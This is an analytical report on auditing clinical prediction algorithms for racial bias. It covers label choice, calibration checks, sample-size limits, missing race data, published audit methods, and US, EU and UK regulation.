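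| Tool | What it should measure | What it measures instead | Why groups may differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency Severity Index | Need for immediate attention | A nurse's rating and expected use of resources | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care depending on race and insurance |
| Missed-appointment score | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to getting there |
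| Disease prediction | New illness | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
| Mobility score used at discharge | Ability to live at home without help | Physical movement | The same limitation is harder to manage on a low income |

Obermeyer and colleagues found mismatches like these far more often than they found tools that predicted the right thing but did it badly for some groups. The organisations they worked with were not a random sample, so this doesn't show how common either fault is across medicine.

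The auditor next needs a measure of need that doesn't share the label's fault. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for testing clinical tools before hospitals start using them, set three conditions for it:

- It must not be calculated from the label, or from the data that went into the label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people used.
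- It must come from outside the data that feed the tool.

Deaths after discharge, taken from outside records, meet these conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues also accept nurses' urgency ratings and triage levels. That seems too generous, because such measures can be independent of the label and still reflect unequal treatment. Nurses in Kaiser Permanente's hospitals undertriaged Black patients more often than white patients, and the playbook lists the Emergency Severity Index as a tool at high risk of bias.

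Few measures fully meet this standard. The 2019 audit of the cost score counted chronic conditions, which are recorded only if a doctor diagnoses them, and the tool itself used earlier diagnoses as inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures. If Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score, whether judged by diagnoses, blood pressure or blood sugar, a flaw in any one measure is unlikely to explain the difference.

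RISED reports a result on this test for every tool but never fails a tool because of it. Bellibatlu and colleagues' reason is that the result depends on which measure the auditor picks. But a score that predicted cost accurately for everyone could pass the framework's other tests. RISED would require the hospital to obtain a better measure of need, but would not stop it from using the score in the meantime. RISED therefore can't be relied on to stop the best-known kind of biased tool.

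The comparison is simple. The auditor divides patients into perhaps ten bands by score and plots each group's average need in each band. If the line for Black patients is higher, they have to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

Comparing predictions with the label is a good first check because it takes little work and catches tools that are inaccurate for one group. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, did a basic version of this for three diabetes scores. For the eight years to 2007, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score predicted that 7% of white adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes. According to national records, the actual figures were 5% and 8%. The ARIC score, which includes race as an input, overestimated risk by a factor of 2.3 for white adults and 1.2 for Black adults, so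 including race did not make it well calibrated. The predictions came from a survey and the outcomes from a separate surveillance system, so small differences would be weak evidence of miscalibration, but these differences are large.

The threshold determines which patients get a service, so the auditor also compares the average need of flagged patients in each group. Moving the threshold slightly shows how many people are close to it. Under RISED, a tool fails if moving the threshold changes the decision for more than 10% of patients, but the default test uses thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90. Few hospitals would consider such a wide range, and in one national health survey the decision changed for 64% of people. It would be more useful to move the hospital's actual threshold by a few points and count the changed decisions in each group.

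The kind of bias an auditor should look for also depends on the decision. At one academic medical centre, the playbook's team studied emergency triage. They concentrated on missed cases because a quick first look at a patient takes little effort, while missing a critical illness is dangerous. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team identified cases of each in the hospital's records using diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. Triage caught these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. For a care management programme with few places, the playbook gives more weight to calibration, because giving a place to someone who doesn't need it deprives someone who does.

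If the audit finds a fault, the playbook recommends retraining the tool on a better label if one exists. Otherwise, the hospital can collect new data, and if that fails, it should stop using the tool. After a repair, the auditor repeats the comparison on patients whose records were not used to find or fix the fault.

### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a clinic's tool flags 150 patients, 27 of them Black, and the Black patients have one more chronic condition on average than the other 123. Whether this could be luck depends on how much patients differ from one another. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 3 (an assumed figure), the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

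3 × √(1/27 + 1/123) = 0.64

The one-condition gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they discount chance as the explanation. The table compares this clinic with a large health system that has the same gap and the same mix of patients.

| Flagged patients | Black patients among them | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
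| 150 | 27 | 0.64 | 1.6 | −0.25 to 2.25 conditions |
| 3,000 | 540 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.72 to 1.28 conditions |

The small clinic's data are consistent with both no gap and a gap of two conditions. If the true gap were one condition, an audit of this size would miss it about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the clinic would need about 480 flagged patients, or about 16,000 patients in total if the tool flags 3% of them.

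A small clinic that finds "no significant difference" has learned very little and shouldn't call its tool fair. It could combine several years of records, although the same patients will often reappear, and each repeat adds less information. A better option is to pool data with other clinics that use the same tool, or to ask the vendor for results from all its customers. The clinic could also compare patients at every score instead of only those above the threshold. That uses more data, but it can hide a problem among the sickest patients, where the cost score's bias was largest.

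Differences in missed cases take even more data to detect, because only patients who are ill can be missed. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated audits looking for a gap of 5 percentage points. The audits found the gap 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group and 73% of the time with 8,000.

### Audits that fail without warning

Roy and colleagues looked for ways that KAISEN, a set of audit methods, could fail. They invented patients for 16 diseases, planted biases in the data, and checked whether each method found the biases. Because they knew the right answer, they could tell when an audit got it wrong, but invented data can't show how biased real tools are.

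Roy and colleagues tested a method meant to determine whether a bias arises because the model relies too heavily on inputs that stand in for a patient's social position, or because the recorded outcomes are less accurate for one group. When they gave it the right list of stand-in inputs, the method classified all 144 test cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and its output contained no sign that anything was wrong. A hospital auditing a tool it has bought may well have an incomplete list.

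Small groups caused a similar problem. Error rates differed between age groups by an average of 11 percentage points, but the smallest age group had so few ill patients that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The audit found no significant age difference in any of the 16 diseases. Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result, which would be easy to do and would stop people from assuming that no gap exists when an audit finds none.

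They also compared two repairs that don't change the model. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 trials. Recalibrating the scores within each group made the predicted risks more accurate, but narrowed the gap in only 19 trials and widened it in 28. This is the conflict between calibration and equal error rates again, and a hospital has to decide which it wants before it picks a repair.

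### Errors that cancel out

A tool can be right on average because its overestimates for some patients offset its underestimates for others. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a local audit that looks for such errors. Software first sorts patients into "pockets" of people who are similar in the ways that predict the outcome, without using race or the tool's errors. Using a separate set of patients, the auditor then compares predictions with outcomes in each pocket and checks whether the error differs between groups within it. The auditor reports pockets with too few patients as untested.

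Modenesi and colleagues tried this on the synthetic hospital data that the 2019 researchers released, which contains 48,784 patient-years. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. Overall, it predicted 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the total, it predicted 0.78 too few. In the four healthier groups, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many.

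The local audit also separated two sources of the racial gap. Across all patients, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients. This was partly because the score underrated everyone in the high blood pressure pocket, which contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white patient-years. But even within that pocket, it underrated Black patients by 0.61 more. Correcting the score for very sick patients in general would address the first source, but the second needs a different remedy, such as a new label.

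Modenesi and colleagues tested that remedy by training two otherwise identical models, one to predict cost and one to predict the number of conditions. The model trained on conditions had no detectable error in any pocket of patients, and its overall racial gap was only 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions relative to men's by 0.73, a gap the original study had not looked for. A hospital using that model would have ranked men as healthier than equally ill women. The commercial score had a much smaller gender gap, 0.11. All these results come from synthetic data, which may not preserve every pattern in the real records.

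In simulations with planted gaps between racial or other groups, the method located the gaps better than the best alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did badly when the tool's errors were unrelated to the factors that predict the outcome. It also can't detect a flaw in the outcome measure itself. The audit of the care management data worked only because the records included a better measure than cost.

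Even large datasets may not allow a local audit. Modenesi and colleagues studied 91,713 intensive care stays at 147 hospitals but could not compare Hispanic and white patients. Most of the Hispanic patients were in a handful of hospitals, so any difference might have reflected those hospitals rather than the score.

### A warning from a thousand patients

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called AEquity for detecting a bad label before developers build a tool with it. AEquity trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many examples the network needs to learn each group. If the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk are alike, the network should need a similar number of examples for each group.

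Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to 1,024 patients from the care management data, half of them Black. When total cost defined who was high-risk, the estimates for the two groups differed by a factor of about 1.4. They also differed clearly when avoidable cost was the label. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity therefore flagged both cost labels but not the one based on illness, using about 3% of the data.

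The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which label was better. AEquity measures whether the high-risk patients in two groups resemble each other, not whether the right patients were classed as high-risk. A label that missed the same kinds of sick patients in both groups could still score well. Among low-risk patients, all three labels showed differences, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't pinpoint the cause. It seems most useful as a cheap early warning that a developer should investigate further.

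They also used AEquity to decide which patients' chest X-rays to add to a training set. With one model, this reduced the racial gap in accuracy by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The gap shrank less with a more accurate model. For a collapsed lung, it fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

### Patients whose race is missing

All these methods require the auditor to know which group each patient belongs to. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 American primary care practices. Race was recorded late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half.

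The patients whose data came late were older, saw doctors more often and had more illness, so leaving them out can distort an audit. Suppose a tool flags 100 Black patients who average 5 chronic conditions, and white patients who average 4. If the hospital knows the race of only 60 of the Black patients, and those 60 average 4.5 conditions, an audit will find half the true gap because it leaves out the other 40, who average 5.75.

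Gosciak and colleagues tested how much missing race data matters by calculating illness and testing rates for early 2018 twice. They first used the race data available at the time, when 41% of patients had none, and then used the complete data. The early figures understated the share of Hispanic patients who had a blood sugar test by 5.6 percentage points. In Arkansas, the early figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure rates between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

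The playbook suggests filling such gaps by inferring race from surnames and addresses. Gosciak and colleagues tried a version that also uses first names, but it did little to correct the group comparisons. It identified Hispanic patients well but American Indian and Alaska Native patients poorly, and it often overestimated illness rates in minority groups. Waiting for more complete records worked better. After three years, race was recorded for nearly everyone and the average error had almost vanished, but a faulty tool could do a lot of harm in that time. A hospital can audit early and repeat the audit as the records fill in. Even the later audits would miss people whose race is never recorded, and the study excluded them.

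Developers often publish too little about a tool for outsiders to judge whether it is biased. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, drew up ten questions for reviewers, including whether data were missing more often for some groups and whether the label was a biased proxy. When they tried the questions on a widely used set of heart disease equations, they could not answer several because the developers had not reported the information. The expert input behind the list is fairly limited, since only 9 of the 21 experts they surveyed replied. A hospital could still send the questions to a vendor before buying a tool.

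### Do redesigns reduce disparities in practice?

The US Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review the evidence on clinical algorithms and race. The resulting report, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, appeared in December 2023 and covered 58 studies. Of the 17 that examined a tool's effect on disparities, 11 found that it maintained or worsened them, 5 that it might reduce them, and 1 that it made no difference. Researchers tend to study tools they already suspect, so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for clinical tools in general. None of the 17 studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers judged all of them to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

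Another 44 studies looked at repairs (three are counted in both groups). More than half of the repairs removed an input, usually race, and 21 of the studies concerned the kidney formula. Other repairs added or replaced inputs, or used more representative patients. AHRQ found that several kinds of repair had worked in some setting, but none was best overall.

Only 7 of the review's 58 studies followed patients whose doctors used the tool, or reported what happened to patients. The other 51 estimated what would happen, usually by running a tool on stored records. A follow-up review, *The Impact of Health Care Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2024), extended the search to September 2023. Of its 63 studies, 51 were modelling exercises and one was a randomised trial, according to HCN's *Algorithms at the Intersection of Technology and Equity in Healthcare*.

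Most of the gains from redesigned tools are simulated. The 84% reduction in the cost score's bias came from recalculating scores for past patients, and the clinic schedules that equalised waiting times were also tested only in simulations. These results show that a better tool would choose different people. Those people would benefit only if hospitals adopted the tool, doctors followed it, and patients received the service and were helped by it. The Camden trial gives reason to doubt that the service helps.

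The clearest observed gain is the rise in transplants among Black patients after they got back the waiting time they had lost because of the kidney formula. The change was mandatory nationwide, and it altered patients' places in the queue directly, so it didn't depend on doctors acting on a score. Hospitals could test other redesigns by introducing them at different clinics in random order and comparing who receives care. AHRQ called for real-world experiments of this kind before tools are widely used.

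### Who has to check

American hospitals have a legal duty not to discriminate through their tools, but federal law doesn't require the audit described above. This duty comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The early proposal for the rule that Gulamali and colleagues quote only prohibited discrimination through clinical algorithms. The final rule of May 2024 also required hospitals to start doing two things by May 2025: make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

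This directs hospitals' attention to inputs, although the worst fault in the cost score was its label. The cost score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it, but someone checking the list for tools that use race would have skipped it.

Such a tool can still be unlawful if it harms one group without good reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. The playbook compares it to a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system used size as a proxy for strength, which discriminated against female applicants. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. A hospital is therefore less likely to face federal action over an unintentionally biased score, although the ban on discrimination remains.

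A 2024 federal transparency rule known as HTI-1 applies instead to developers of certified health records software. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, it requires them to show clinicians what inputs and logic their decision-support tools use and how well the tools work for different groups. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. Without them, a hospital would have to get the same information through its contract with the vendor.

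The government has also weakened the incentive to measure disparities. Gosciak and colleagues describe a federal measure, withdrawn in 2025, that asked hospitals to report whether they were making equity a priority. They also note that states must break down their main Medicaid quality figures by race from 2027. Those figures would show disparities in care, but not whether a tool had caused them.

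Some states go further. California requires hospitals to publish yearly equity reports with a plan of action, and Michigan ties some Medicaid payments to reducing disparities on five measures, including diabetes tests and care after childbirth. Since January 2025, California has also required health insurers to apply AI fairly and without discrimination when they use it to decide whether treatment is necessary. Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but later postponed its start date.

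The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. It classes many clinical tools as high-risk, and their makers must check the training data for bias, pass an assessment and provide for human oversight. But for AI in medical devices, these duties were not due to start until August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. In Britain, the Equality Act already requires NHS bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages, but it doesn't specify how to test a tool.

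Many hospitals have relied on others to test their predictive models. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals used such models, most of them from the supplier of their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local patients and 44% had checked for bias. The survey came before the new federal rules, so more hospitals may test now.

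A tool can perform much worse in a hospital than in its supplier's tests. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it had passed its developer's own tests. The supplier has since revised it. In the 2023 survey, hospitals with healthy finances and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to test locally. Small and poor hospitals are therefore the least likely to discover that a tool is biased, and they often have too few patients to detect the bias even if they test for it.
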